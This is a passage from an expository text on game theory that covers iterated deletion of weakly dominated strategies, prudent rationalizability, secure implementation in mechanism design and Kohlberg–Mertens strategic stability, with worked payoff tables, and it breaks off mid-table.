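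Under nice weak dominance, the order of deletion can affect only which of several payoff-equivalent strategies remain. In the smaller game, this procedure removes only M and B. In the game at the start of this section, it removes R after B, because both players get 2 from T whatever player 2 does.

Marx and Swinkels also identify games in which all weak dominance is nice in their sense. Roughly, if a player is indifferent between two of their strategies given the others' choices, the others must be indifferent too. The exact condition also covers mixtures. In these games, any order of weak deletion leads to equivalent results. In other games, nice weak dominance still gives an upper bound on what any order of weak deletion can leave.

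An earlier working paper with the same title, *Order Independence for Iterated Weak Dominance*, notes that the condition holds for the strategic form of any tree with generic payoffs. In a tree without chance moves, it holds because any two strategies of a player, against fixed choices by the others, lead either to the same endpoint, where everyone gets the same payoffs, or to different endpoints, where that player gets different payoffs.

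Conditional dominance compares strategies only where a given information set can be reached. Chen and Micali proved that in finite games with perfect recall and no chance moves, every order of repeatedly deleting conditionally dominated strategies leads to the same set of endpoints, even with ties. The surviving strategies may differ, as in a game they take from Andrés Perea, in which Player 1 chooses Out or In, and after In the players choose simultaneously.

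| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |
| In, then U | 2, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| In, then D | 1, 1 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

One order deletes as much as possible in each round:

1. Out gives more than "In, then U", and X gives player 2 more than Z whenever player 1 goes In. Delete "In, then U" and Z.
2. Player 1 can now go In only to play D. Y is then better than X for player 2, and Out is better than D for player 1. Delete X and "In, then D".

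This leaves Out and Y. Another order deletes Z first. U is then better than D, so "In, then D" is deleted next. X is better than Y against U, so then Y is deleted. Finally, Out dominates "In, then U", which leaves Out and X. The two orders lead to different predictions about what player 2 would have done, but player 1 chooses Out in both.

To prove the general result, Chen and Micali use a relation they call distinguishable dominance. One strategy dominates another in this sense if the two sometimes lead to different plays and the first gives its player a higher payoff whenever they do. Chen and Micali show that, starting from the full game, the possible orders of deletion are the same as under conditional dominance. They then want to show that whenever a game can be reduced in two ways, further deletions can bring the two results back together.

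Deleting dominated strategies is not always enough for the proof, because removing an opponent's strategy may remove the only case in which two strategies lead to different plays, and then neither dominates the other. The proof therefore also allows deleting or replacing strategies that have become indistinguishable. This does not change the set of endpoints, so all complete reductions have the same endpoints.

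In games of perfect information, repeated weak deletion is closely related to backward induction. Apt and Simon (2023), in *Iterated Elimination of Weakly Dominated Strategies in Well-Founded Games*, describe the standard result for finite games without ties. If one deletes strategies in the order in which backward induction rejects their moves, the remaining game has a single outcome and contains the only subgame perfect equilibrium. They also report that *n* − 1 rounds of simultaneous weak deletion are enough to solve a zero-sum game of perfect information with *n* possible outcomes. Chess has three outcomes, so two rounds would be enough under rules that make every game finite, although the table of strategies is too large to write down.

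When payoffs are tied, weak dominance can remove a strategy that backward induction allows. In one of Apt and Simon's examples, player 1 can get 2 by making a good choice, or can rely on player 2, who always gets 0 and so has no reason to choose well. Relying on player 2 is part of a subgame perfect equilibrium in which player 2 does choose well, but weak dominance removes that strategy, as it removed Pass in the task game.

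### Caution and repeated deletion

The order problem reflects a conflict between admissibility and repeated deletion. Admissibility requires a player to take every opposing strategy into account, if only to break ties, but repeated deletion then requires the player to ignore some of them. In the game at the start of this section, player 1 deletes B in step 1, so player 2 has to act in step 2 as if B did not exist. Hillas and Kohlberg say that such procedures implicitly treat strategies deleted later as infinitely more likely than those deleted earlier.

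Dekel and Fudenberg (1990), in *Rational Behavior with Payoff Uncertainty*, asked how much repeated deletion remains justified if players have small doubts about each other's payoffs. They concluded that one round of weak deletion is justified, followed by any number of rounds of strict deletion. Each player knows their own payoffs, so they can avoid weakly dominated strategies. Predicting what the others will avoid is less safe, because a tiny doubt about payoffs can reverse a comparison that depends on a tie, though not a strict one.

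They consider sequences of games in which chance first selects each player's payoffs, with the probability of the original payoffs approaching 1 along the sequence. They prove that a combination of strategies survives their procedure exactly when it is the limit of combinations that survive full repeated weak deletion in the games of some such sequence.

Their proof gives each player an extra type who is indifferent among all strategies. Everyone has the original payoffs with probability 1 − 1/*n*. The remaining probability is divided equally among the cases in which one player has the original payoffs and the others are indifferent. With two players and *n* = 10, a player with the original payoffs believes with probability 18/19 that the other has them too.

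In the game at the start of this section, the indifferent type of player 1 has no reason to avoid B, so B never disappears entirely. If the ordinary player 1 chooses T and the indifferent one is more likely to choose B than M, then player 2 should respond to an unexpected move with R. The ordinary player 1 should then choose T, however large *n* is.

The Dekel–Fudenberg procedure therefore deletes B and stops. R isn't strictly dominated, because it still ties with L against T, so the segment remains. In the signalling model, the procedure also brings back the separating outcomes above *e* = 1. If every level of education has a few low-productivity workers who study for pleasure, employers have a reason to distrust any level that high-productivity workers do not choose.

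Hillas and Kohlberg consider the procedure the only well-motivated strengthening of repeated strict deletion. They point out that Tilman Börgers derived it from the assumption that rationality is "almost" common knowledge. It also follows from including admissibility in the definition of rationality and assuming that everyone knows everyone is rational in this sense. But the procedure can be very permissive. Dekel and Fudenberg show that it allows cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times, which Nash equilibrium rules out.

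In 2008, Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler instead used lexicographic beliefs to keep both caution and repeated deletion. A player "assumes" that the others are rational if the player considers all their strategies possible but treats the rational ones as infinitely more likely than the rest. In the opening game, player 2 might rank T as most likely, then M, then B. Player 2 is indifferent against T, so M breaks the tie in favour of L and B has no effect on the choice. Player 2 is still cautious because the ranking includes B.

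"Admissibility in Games" shows that rationality together with *m* levels of assumptions about the other players' rationality gives exactly the strategies that survive *m* + 1 rounds of simultaneously deleting weakly dominated strategies. The result requires a model that contains every belief players might hold about each other. In any finite game, the deletion ends after finitely many rounds, so finitely many levels are enough. But in such a model, if beliefs vary continuously, no state satisfies all infinitely many levels at once unless the players are indifferent among all outcomes. Each new level can require a further distinction between more and less likely possibilities, and a player's belief is a finite list of probability distributions, which can make only finitely many such distinctions.

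Other ways of ranking unlikely strategies lead to different results. In *Iterated Backward Inference* (Schulte, 2003), players rank how likely another player's options are by that player's preferences. If everyone knows that someone prefers $200 to $100, they treat $100 as an infinitely less likely choice than $200, even if they expect that person to take $300. When players choose complete strategies simultaneously, this ranking leads to the Dekel–Fudenberg procedure.

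In the opening game, everyone knows that player 1 prefers T to B, but whether player 1 prefers M to B depends on what player 2 will do. Schulte's principle therefore lets player 2 consider B more likely than M. Brandenburger and colleagues don't allow this, because M could be a rational choice and B could not. Their ranking seems more sensible here. If player 2 learns that player 1 did not choose T, player 2 has more reason to suspect that player 1 was optimistic than that player 1 chose something certain to be worse. But that judgement depends on player 2 being much surer of player 1's payoffs than of player 1's expectations.

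### Prudent rationalizability

A player in a game tree may have to revise their beliefs several times. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper proposed prudent rationalizability for cautious players in this position. Each round of elimination keeps the strategies that are optimal under suitable beliefs at the player's information sets. If any of the opponents' strategies that survived the previous round can reach an information set, the player's beliefs there must give positive probability to all the surviving strategies that can reach it and to no others.

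This definition deletes strategies but does not build up a single set of beliefs. A belief used in the second round may assign zero probability to strategies that the first round required players to consider possible. Heifetz and colleagues left open whether one could define the same concept by progressively restricting beliefs.

*Prudent Rationalizability and the Best Rationalization Principle* (De Vito, 2025) shows that one can. It uses probabilities that may be infinitesimal, meaning positive but smaller than every positive real number. A player can then consider a strategy possible and still treat it as infinitely less likely than another. At every information set that a surviving strategy of the opponents can reach, the player must consider each surviving strategy that leads there infinitely more likely than all the deleted strategies that lead there.

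Suppose player 2 in the opening game assigns infinitesimal probability *ε* to M, *ε*² to B and the rest to T. If player 1 does not choose T, Bayes' rule gives M probability 1/(1 + *ε*) and B probability *ε*/(1 + *ε*). R is worth only an infinitesimal amount to player 2, while L is worth almost 1. If player 1 considers R infinitely less likely than L, player 1 expects almost 4 from M and chooses it.

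The player has to apply this condition to the survivors of every earlier round, not only the latest. If an opponent's move is inconsistent with two rounds of reasoning but consistent with one, the player falls back on the one-round explanation and still assumes the opponent is rational. Battigalli named this the best rationalization principle, under which players attribute to their opponents the most sophisticated reasoning that fits the opponents' behaviour.

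De Vito proves that, at each round, these restrictions give exactly the strategies that survive repeated simultaneous weak deletion. The result requires treating strategies as the same if they differ only at excluded information sets. He also states the theorem for strategies that must be optimal even at those sets, but the delay game is a counterexample to that version. The strategy of taking the money now and planning to play Wrong after waiting is undominated, although Wrong would not be optimal if the player had waited.

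The result gives repeated admissibility a clear interpretation in terms of beliefs during play, even though one can compute it from the strategic form. De Vito does not yet derive the procedure from a complete model of players' beliefs about each other's beliefs, and he describes that derivation as work in progress.

The version without caution is called strong or extensive-form rationalizability, and repeated conditional strict dominance characterises it. Caution does more than add restrictions to it. A cautious player may reject a strategy that an incautious one would use, which changes how others interpret that player's moves. The April 2026 version of Schipper's paper reports a 2024 result by Emiliano Catonini that repeated admissibility can lead to outcomes that strong rationalizability excludes. This cannot happen in static games.

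### Players who do not know all the moves

Heifetz, Meier and Schipper had already extended strong rationalizability to games in which some players are unaware of some moves, and they designed prudent rationalizability for the same setting. Caution matters especially in these games because a player without it might tell an opponent about a very harmful move and expect the opponent not to use it. Under prudent rationalizability, the player must take that risk into account.

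The new version of Schipper's paper proves that repeated conditional strict dominance gives strong rationalizability in these games and that repeated conditional weak dominance gives prudent rationalizability. The method uses a separate payoff table for each view of the game that a player might have. If a partial strategy is dominated in a table with fewer moves, the method also deletes every strategy containing it from the tables with more moves. Better-informed players can then predict what an unaware opponent will do.

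In Schipper's example, Rowena decides whether to tell Colin about a move called M, and the two then choose simultaneously. If she doesn't tell him, he thinks B and S are the only moves either of them has. Under strong rationalizability, he chooses M if he knows about it and B if he doesn't. Rowena can work this out, so she keeps M secret and plays it herself.

Suppose that Colin knows about M from the start but can use it only if Rowena makes it available. He understands that she could play M against him, and both B and S remain possible for him when he cannot use M. Rowena may then make M available or withhold it. The prediction has changed because Colin understands the game differently, although he has the same moves as before after each of Rowena's choices.

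In games without unawareness, Adam Brandenburger and Amanda Friedenberg showed in 2011 that repeated conditional weak dominance removes the same strategies in every round as repeated admissibility in the strategic form. With unawareness, admissibility has to be defined at information sets, and Schipper proves that repeating this version also gives prudent rationalizability.

### Deleting first and refining afterwards

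Since no refinement discussed in the previous section eliminates (T, R) from the opening game, one might first delete dominated strategies repeatedly and then apply a refinement to what remains. This would also leave a smaller game to analyse. Koriyama and Núñez (2013), in *Hybrid Procedures*, asked whether the refinement would also accept the resulting equilibria in the full game. It doesn't always, even though every Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is a Nash equilibrium of the full one.

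A game with two strategies for each player already shows the problem:

| | L | C |
|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| M | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

T weakly dominates M, and L weakly dominates C. The only perfect equilibrium in the strategic form is (T, L). If we delete M but not C, player 2 loses the only reason to avoid C and becomes indifferent between L and C, and (T, C) is perfect in the reduced game.

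In two-player games, deleting all dominated strategies at once in every round solves this problem for perfect equilibrium. Each dominated strategy is gone before the deletion of others can make it undominated, so every perfect equilibrium of the reduced game is also perfect in the full game.

The same problem can arise with three players, even if we delete strictly dominated strategies simultaneously. In an example by van Damme, player 1 chooses T or M, and the other two players each have one strictly dominated strategy. T is better for player 1 if exactly one of them plays the dominated strategy by mistake, and M is better if both do. When mistakes are rare and independent, a single mistake is far more likely than two, so player 1 chooses T in a perfect equilibrium. If we delete the dominated strategies, player 1 always gets 1 and can choose either T or M in a perfect equilibrium. Deletion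 doesn't change the equilibrium payoffs in this game, but Koriyama and Núñez construct another in which it also adds new perfect outcomes.

Proper equilibrium can conflict with repeated deletion even if every order of deletion leaves the same single combination of strategies:

| | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 4 |
| B | 2, 3 | 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 4 |
| M | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

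L strictly dominates C, so we delete C. M then weakly dominates T and B, because all three give player 1 a payoff of 2 against L and M does best against R. Once we delete T and B, L is better than R for player 2, so we delete R. This leaves (M, L), with payoffs (2, 2).

(M, L) is not proper in the full game. If player 1 almost always plays M, C gives player 2 about 0 and R gives about −1. C is therefore the smaller mistake, so properness requires player 2 to play it far more often than R. But T is better than M against C, so player 1 should play T instead.

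In a proper equilibrium, player 1 mixes only if C and R are equally likely mistakes, which requires them to give player 2 the same payoff. Let *t*, *m* and *b* be the probabilities of T, M and B. C gives player 2 −*b* and R gives 4*t* − *m* + 4*b*, so the two are equal when *m* = 4*t* + 5*b*. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, *m* must be between 4/5 and 5/6. Player 2 plays L and gets 3 − *m*, which is between about 2.17 and 2.2, so no proper equilibrium has the payoffs (2, 2).

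Repeated deletion treats C as a less likely mistake by player 2 than R, because C could never be a good choice, while proper equilibrium treats C as more likely, because it lowers player 2's payoff by less when player 1 plays M. In the opening game, ranking mistakes by lost payoff let player 2 attribute an unexpected move to B. In this game, that ranking is at least as natural as the other if C and R happen only by accident, since player 2 has no reason to expect anything other than M.

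Koriyama and Núñez also found conditions under which the conflict disappears. Suppose the game satisfies Marx and Swinkels's condition on ties, including its extension to mixtures, and some order of weak deletion leaves a single combination of strategies. Then every equilibrium of a fully reduced game has the same outcome as some proper equilibrium of the full game. The game in the last table violates the condition on ties because, when player 2 plays L, player 1 is indifferent between T and M, but player 2 gets 3 from one and 2 from the other.

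Neither assumption is enough by itself. The game above is solvable by deletion but violates the condition on ties. Another of their examples satisfies that condition but is not solvable by deletion. In that game, removing two strictly dominated strategies produces proper outcomes that the full game does not have.

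## When one equilibrium remains and when a continuum does

Even one round of eliminating weakly dominated strategies can leave either a single equilibrium or a segment of equilibria. The number is easiest to predict when every player has a weakly dominant strategy.

### None, one or a continuum

Suppose that *s* and *s*′ are both weakly dominant for the same player. Each then does at least as well as the other against anything the opponents do, so the two always give the player the same payoff. Any lottery over them also gives that payoff and is therefore weakly dominant too.

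A dominant lottery can use only dominant pure strategies. Its payoff is a weighted average of the payoffs of the pure strategies it uses, and none of them ever does better than the lottery. None can do worse either, because that would pull the average down.

A player's weakly dominant strategies are therefore all the lotteries over the dominant pure ones. Any combination of dominant strategies is a Nash equilibrium, so the number of equilibria in dominant strategies is

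- zero, if some player has no dominant strategy;
- one, if every player has exactly one;
- a continuum, if every player has at least one dominant pure strategy and some player has two or more.

If every player has a dominant strategy, there are no other undominated equilibria, because all of a player's undominated strategies are then dominant.

The other players' payoffs can still vary across the continuum. Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, describe a veto rule under which a group adopts a project only if every member says yes. Yes is dominant for a member who gains from the project, no is dominant for one who loses, and both are dominant for one who is indifferent. Suppose two members would gain 5 each and a third is indifferent. If the third says yes with probability *p*, the other two expect 5*p* each. Every *p* gives an equilibrium in dominant strategies,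 so their expected payoffs range from 0 to 5.

Saijo and colleagues identify when this cannot happen in mechanisms that ask people to report their preferences and make truth-telling a dominant strategy. Their condition is called weak non-bossiness. If changing one person's report could alter the outcome, the same change must affect that person's own payoff in at least one case, though the others' reports may be different in that case. Any lie that could alter the outcome therefore lowers the liar's payoff in some case, so the lie is not dominant.

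### The second-price auction

In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, a losing bidder can raise the price the winner pays without lowering their own payoff. The auction is still weakly non-bossy, because the same change of bid would lower the loser's payoff if the rival had made a certain different bid.

Suppose an object is worth *v* to a bidder. Bidding a different amount changes the outcome only if the rival's bid lies between that amount and *v* (or ties with one of them). The bidder then misses a profitable purchase if the bid was below *v*, or buys at a loss if it was above. Bidding *v* is therefore the only dominant strategy.

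Small changes to the rules produce the other two cases:

- Suppose bids must be in whole dollars, a coin toss settles ties, and the object is worth $9.50 to the bidder. Against a bid of $9, the best replies are $10 or more. Against a bid of $10, they are $9 or less. No bid is best in both cases, so the bidder has no dominant strategy.
- Suppose the seller refuses bids below $8 and the object is worth $6. Every bid below $8 loses and costs nothing, so all of them are dominant.

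To find the Nash equilibria of the ordinary auction, suppose the object is worth 10 to bidder 1 and 6 to bidder 2, who bid *b*₁ and *b*₂. A coin toss again settles ties, and each bidder knows the other's value. We consider only equilibria in which neither bidder randomises.

1. Suppose bidder 1 wins. Bidder 1 must not regret paying *b*₂, so *b*₂ is at most 10. Bidder 2 must not want to outbid bidder 1, so *b*₁ is at least 6. Every pair with *b*₁ > *b*₂ that meets these conditions is an equilibrium.
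2. Suppose bidder 2 wins. By the same reasoning, *b*₁ is at most 6 and *b*₂ is at least 10.
3. Suppose they tie at *b*. Bidder 1 is content to leave the result to a coin only if *b* = 10, and bidder 2 only if *b* = 6, so no tie is an equilibrium.

The equilibria fill two regions of the plane. In the region where bidder 1 wins, the price can be anything from 0 to 10. In the other region, bidder 2 wins despite valuing the object less, so total surplus is 4 lower. For example, if bidder 2 bids 12 and bidder 1 bids 0, bidder 2 gets the object for nothing, and bidder 1 would have to pay 12 to win it.

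Weak dominance reduces both regions to the single point (10, 6), where bidder 1 wins and pays 6. For bidder 2, a bid of 6 weakly dominates a bid of 12, which would lose money if bidder 1 bid 8. The bid of 12 resembles the threat to play R in the game with T, M and B, since it costs bidder 2 nothing as long as bidder 1 bids low.

### Mechanisms with no bad equilibria

A mechanism designer may not want to rely on people avoiding dominated strategies. Saijo and colleagues therefore ask for secure implementation, which means that each person has a dominant strategy and that every Nash equilibrium, including the one in dominant strategies, leads to the desired outcome.

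They show that this requires what they call the rectangular property. Suppose each person would do equally well by lying or telling the truth, given the others' lies. Since the truth is always a best reply, each lie is then a best reply too, and the lies form a Nash equilibrium. They must therefore lead to the same outcome as the truth. The auction fails this test when bidder 1 bids 0 and bidder 2 bids 12. Bidder 1 would still get nothing by bidding his true value of 10, and bidder 2 would still win for free by bidding his true value of 6. But bidder 2 gets the object, whereas truthful bids would give it to bidder 1.

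Saijo and colleagues prove that secure implementation is possible if truth-telling is a dominant strategy and the rectangular property holds. They also prove that no mechanism can securely implement the choice with the highest total value when the decision is yes or no and people's values can be any number.

It is easier to get a single equilibrium when the decision can vary continuously. Suppose two people share a room and each loses the square of the difference between the temperature and their ideal. A mechanism sets the temperature *y* to the average of their reports and charges each person the square of the difference between *y* and the other's report. If person 1's ideal is *θ* and person 2 reports *r*, person 1 loses (*y* − *θ*)² + (*y* − *r*)². This is smallest when *y* is halfway between *θ* and *r*, which person 1 can achieve only by reporting *θ*. Reporting truthfully is therefore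 the only best reply to any report, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both people to do so.

In *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006), Cason, Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato tested two mechanisms in which truth-telling is dominant, one with many Nash equilibria and one with only one. Subjects played their dominant strategies clearly more often in the mechanism with a single equilibrium.

This suggests that people will not necessarily find a dominant strategy just because one exists. But the number of equilibria may not directly cause the difference in behavior. Extra equilibria exist because some lies don't lower the liar's payoff given what the other person is doing, so a subject who tells one gets no feedback that it was a mistake. In the temperature mechanism, every lie lowers the liar's payoff. Learning from experience could therefore explain the difference even if subjects never thought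 about equilibrium.

The experimenters have also changed their description of how common a continuum of Nash equilibria is. The 2003 version of *Secure Implementation Experiments* (Saijo, Cason and Sjostrom, 2003) said that "almost all" mechanisms with truthful dominant strategies have one, while the 2006 version says "many" do.

### Three sources of a continuum

The auction has so many equilibria because a loser's payoff does not depend on the size of the losing bid, so different losing bids tie. Weak dominance removes such equilibria if one of the tied strategies is never worse than the other and is better in some case. It keeps them if the strategies tie in every case, as they do for the indifferent member under the veto rule. The equilibria in such a continuum can have different outcomes. Small independent changes to the payoffs at the game's endpoints would break the ties.

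The segment in the game with T, M and B exists because player 2's information set is not reached when player 1 chooses T, so player 2's plan has no effect. For the same reason, all equilibria in the segment have the same outcome. The segment would still exist if the payoffs changed slightly. The two continua in Selten's three-player game also arise from unreached information sets. Weak dominance removes the segment in the original game but keeps all of it in the variant where player 2 gets 2 after B and R. In that variant, any mixture of L and R is a best response to a full-support belief that makes M and B equally likely.

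A player who chooses Out never reaches their own information sets after In, so they can combine Out with any plan for those sets. These combinations always have equal payoffs, so none of them weakly dominates another. Theorists often merge them into a single strategy, which turns the strategic form into the reduced strategic form. This removes this kind of continuum without affecting play.

The table summarises how to tell them apart.

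| Source of the continuum | Can the outcome vary? | Does it survive small payoff changes? | Does weak dominance remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff ties | yes | no | sometimes |
| Unreached information sets | no | yes | sometimes |
| Excluded information sets | no | yes | never |

### The shape of the set in two-player games

With two players, the undominated equilibria always form a finite number of polytopes, which may overlap. A polytope is a point, a line segment, a polygon without dents, or a higher-dimensional shape of the same kind. To see why, let *A* be a set of player 1's pure strategies and *B* a set of player 2's.

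1. Take all of player 2's mixed strategies that use only members of *B* and make every member of *A* a best reply. These conditions are linear in player 2's probabilities, so the strategies form a polytope, which may be empty.
2. Do the same for player 1, with *A* and *B* swapped.
3. Pair any strategy from one polytope with any strategy from the other. Each player then uses only best replies, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium appears in this way if *A* and *B* are the sets of pure strategies that the players actually use.
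4. Keep only those sets *A* and *B* whose members are all best replies to a single full-support belief. By the full-support theorem, these are the sets whose mixtures are undominated.

There are finitely many choices of *A* and *B*, so there are finitely many polytopes. Step 4 works because whether a mixture is dominated depends on which pure strategies it uses, not on their probabilities.

In the variant of the T, M and B game, *A* = {T} and *B* = {L, R} give the segment where player 2 plans R with probability at least 3/5. *A* = {M} and *B* = {L} give the isolated point (M, L). No other choice of sets adds another equilibrium.

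A two-player game therefore has either finitely many undominated equilibria or a continuum of them. It cannot have an infinite list of separate ones.

With three players, the pieces can be curved because the equilibrium conditions multiply different players' probabilities. Suppose players 1 and 2 always get 0. Player 3 chooses between a sure 1/4 and a bet that pays 1 if player 1 plays T and player 2 plays L, and 0 otherwise. If these moves have probabilities *p* and *q*, player 3 can randomise in equilibrium only if *pq* = 1/4, which defines a curve.

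### One outcome for each component

The number of equilibria matters less if they all lead to the same play. Govindan and Wilson note that any game tree with generic payoffs has only finitely many equilibrium outcomes. Roughly, if a player randomises at an information set that play reaches, the others' probabilities must make that player indifferent. With generic payoffs, these conditions leave only isolated possibilities along the path of play.

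It follows that all equilibria in a component have the same outcome. The outcome changes continuously as one moves through a component, and it cannot move continuously from one member of a finite list to another. (The signalling model had a continuum of outcomes, but its workers could choose any amount of education, so its tree was not finite.)

In a finite tree with generic payoffs, weak dominance changes the predicted play only if it removes an entire component of the set of Nash equilibria. Removing part of a component narrows down what players might have done in parts of the tree that play doesn't reach, but the observed play stays the same.

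### Why solutions became sets of equilibria

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, gave reasons not to choose the most reasonable equilibrium from a component whose members lead to the same play. They listed conditions that a self-enforcing solution should satisfy, including backward induction, repeated dominance and invariance, and proposed a solution concept that selects sets of equilibria. The following game of theirs shows why a single equilibrium cannot always meet such conditions.

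| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| M | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

T strictly dominates M and B, so player 1 plays T in every equilibrium. Player 2 then gets 2 from either move, so T with any mixture of L and R is an equilibrium. None of these mixtures is weakly dominated, since L is better against M and R is better against B.

Suppose that deleting a dominated strategy should not change the solution. If we delete B, L weakly dominates R, so the only undominated equilibrium is (T, L). If we delete M instead, R weakly dominates L, and only (T, R) is left. Player 1 gets 3 in one case and 2 in the other. No single equilibrium can be the solution in both cases, but a set can include both (T, L) and (T, R).

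A second game from Kohlberg and Mertens, which Hillas and Kohlberg also discuss, shows a similar conflict between backward induction and invariance. Invariance requires the solution to depend only on the reduced strategic form, which also leaves out any pure strategy that duplicates a mixture of other pure strategies.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| B | −2, 2 | 2, −2 |
| M | 2, −2 | −2, 2 |

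Let player 1 first choose between T and continuing. After continuing, player 1 chooses M, B or a new move Y, and player 2 chooses L or R without seeing this choice. Y leads to a chance move that gives the payoffs of T with probability *α* and otherwise has the same effect as M. Player 1 could get the same results by randomising between T and M, so adding Y does not change the reduced strategic form.

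However, Y changes the equilibrium of the subgame after player 1 continues. If player 2 plays L with probability *l*, Y is worth *α* + (1 − *α*)(4*l* − 2) to player 1 and B is worth 2 − 4*l*. In the subgame's equilibrium the two values are equal, so *l* = (4 − 3*α*)/(8 − 4*α*). With *α* = 1/2, *l* is 5/12 and player 1 expects 1/3 from continuing, so player 1 chooses T. As *α* approaches 0, *l* approaches 1/2.

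Each tree has only one sequential equilibrium, and player 2's plan in it depends on *α*. A solution that consists of one equilibrium and depends only on the reduced strategic form must therefore fail backward induction in some of the trees. The set of equilibria in which player 1 plays T and player 2 plays *l* with probability from 1/4 to 3/4 contains the sequential equilibrium of every tree.

Hillas and Kohlberg think these conflicts show that demanding a single equilibrium was a mistake. They interpret player 2's mixed strategy as player 1's uncertainty about what player 2 would do. Player 1 only needs to know that T is the best choice, so there may be no reason to specify that uncertainty more precisely.

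Hillas and Kohlberg acknowledge that this argument has a problem when there is a third player. If player 3 has to bet on what player 2 would do, the exact probability of L matters to player 3, even though it doesn't matter to player 1. One can say that the set represents uncertainty among the players, but Hillas and Kohlberg do not know how to formalize that idea.

### Strategic stability

Kohlberg and Mertens called a closed set of equilibria stable if every pattern of sufficiently small mistakes leads to an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Perfect equilibrium requires only that some pattern of mistakes lead to a nearby equilibrium.

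In the game with payoffs of 3 and 2 after T, player 2 should play L if player 1 is more likely to play M than B by mistake, and R if B is the more likely mistake. A stable set must therefore contain both (T, L) and (T, R). These two points are enough, because when M and B are equally likely mistakes, L and R are equally good and there are still equilibria near both points.

This stable set leaves out all the equilibria between its two points. Hillas and Kohlberg mention that stable sets in the original sense are often disconnected in this way. They also cite an example by Faruk Gul in which the outcome of a stable set differs from that of the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium.

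Jean-François Mertens later revised the definition to solve both problems. The equilibria of the games with mistakes must form a connected family that leads to the stable set as the mistakes vanish. This family must also cover all the small mistakes in a robust sense, so that no continuous deformation can make it miss some of them without changing it at the boundary. (The exact condition uses algebraic topology.)

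In the example, the family can pass from L to R only where M and B are equally likely mistakes, and there it includes every mixture of L and R, so the stable set is the whole segment. Govindan and Wilson note that the stable sets of a two-player game are components of its set of perfect equilibria, which are the same as its undominated equilibria. One can therefore find the stable sets by grouping the polytopes described above into connected pieces and checking which pieces are stable.

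Some of these pieces are not stable. In the game that opened the previous section, the segment where player 1 plays T is a component of undominated equilibria, but repeated deletion removes it. Invariance and backward induction can remove it without any deletion:

1. Let player 1 first choose between T, which pays 2, and continuing. After continuing, add a move Y that gives the payoffs of T with probability 3/4 and otherwise has the same effect as M. This leaves the reduced strategic form unchanged.
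2. Y is worth at least 1.5 to player 1, and B is worth at most 1. Player 1 therefore never plays B in an equilibrium of the subgame.
3. Player 2 moves only after M, or after Y has turned into M, so player 2 chooses L.
4. M is now worth 4 to player 1, who therefore continues instead of choosing T.

The segment contains no subgame perfect equilibrium of this tree, so a solution that depends only on the reduced strategic form and always contains a backward induction equilibrium cannot lie entirely within the segment.

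### Axioms for stability

Govindan and Wilson ask whether general principles of this kind lead to stability. Their solution concepts assign to every finite game one or more closed, connected sets of equilibria, which they call solutions. They impose three axioms:

- **Backward induction.** For any tree with perfect recall, each solution contains an equilibrium equivalent to a quasi-perfect equilibrium of the tree.
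- **Irrelevant strategies.** Adding weakly dominated strategies does not change the solutions if the additions are irrelevant in a sense explained below.
- **Irrelevant players.** Adding players whose choices make no difference to the original players' strategic situation does not change the solutions for the original players.

Their main theorem is that stability, in Mertens's revised sense, satisfies all three axioms. It also shows that if the tree has generic payoffs, any other concept that satisfies the axioms must choose solutions that contain stable sets. Each solution has only one outcome when payoffs are generic, so such a concept can select only outcomes of stable sets.

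Admissibility is not one of the axioms, but it strongly affects how Govindan and Wilson define irrelevant strategies. Kohlberg and Mertens had considered requiring that adding a dominated strategy should never change the solution, and they rejected the idea because of a simple example. Suppose player 1 has only T, and player 2 chooses between L and R with payoffs of (3, 2) and (2, 2). Any choice by player 2 is reasonable. Now give player 1 a second strategy, N:

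| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| T | 3, 2 | 2, 2 |
| N | 1, *a* | 1, *b* |

N is strictly dominated whatever *a* and *b* are. If *a* is larger than *b*, L weakly dominates R, and only (T, L) is undominated. If *b* is larger, only (T, R) is. Player 2 has a reason to prefer one move only because player 1 could play N, even though player 1 never would.

Govindan and Wilson therefore require more than dominance. A new strategy is irrelevant only if it adds no equilibria and, near the original game, the other players rank their moves against it as they would against some existing strategy. In the example, this requires *a* = *b*. Player 2 is then indifferent after N, as after T, so N gives no new reason to choose L or R.

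Govindan and Wilson also consider stronger versions of the last two axioms, without this condition on how the other players rank their moves. For generic payoffs, these lead to essential components. After any sufficiently small change in payoffs, there is still an equilibrium near an essential component. Formally, a component is essential if its index, a whole number assigned to it, is not zero. Essential components can include dominated strategies, so Govindan and Wilson, who regard admissibility as fundamental, prefer stability.

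They had used admissibility as an explicit axiom in an earlier paper on two-player games, together with backward induction and a weaker version of the axiom on irrelevant players. With these axioms they proved that each solution is a stable set. Without admissibility, the same axioms imply only that each solution contains a stable set. With more than two players, adding admissibility does not help in the same way, because undominated equilibria need not be perfect.

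The theorem makes a good case for stability, but some of its axioms are less obvious than others. The first axiom uses quasi-perfection, which is stronger than the sequential equilibrium Govindan and Wilson would have preferred, but they say their method of proof requires it. They also do not know whether they need these exact versions of the other two axioms. The theorem covers only generic payoffs, so it does not apply to auctions and elections whose rules create ties.

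Stability is also hard to verify in applications. Govindan and Wilson call this "a forbidding task" and suggest simpler checks, such as repeatedly deleting dominated strategies and focusing on connected sets of undominated equilibria. Weak dominance is therefore still a practical first step, even for someone who accepts the full theory.

### A stable set with several outcomes

When payoffs tie, a stable set can include more than one outcome, even if no moves are hidden. Mertens constructed a two-player game of perfect information that has only one subgame perfect equilibrium and only one stable set, yet the stable set includes different outcomes. The following game has the same features.

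Player 1 chooses Out, which ends the game, or In. After In, player 2 chooses L, which ends the game, or R. After R, player 1 chooses U, which ends the game, or D. After D, player 2 chooses X or Y.

| | L | R, then X | R, then Y |
|---|---|---|---|
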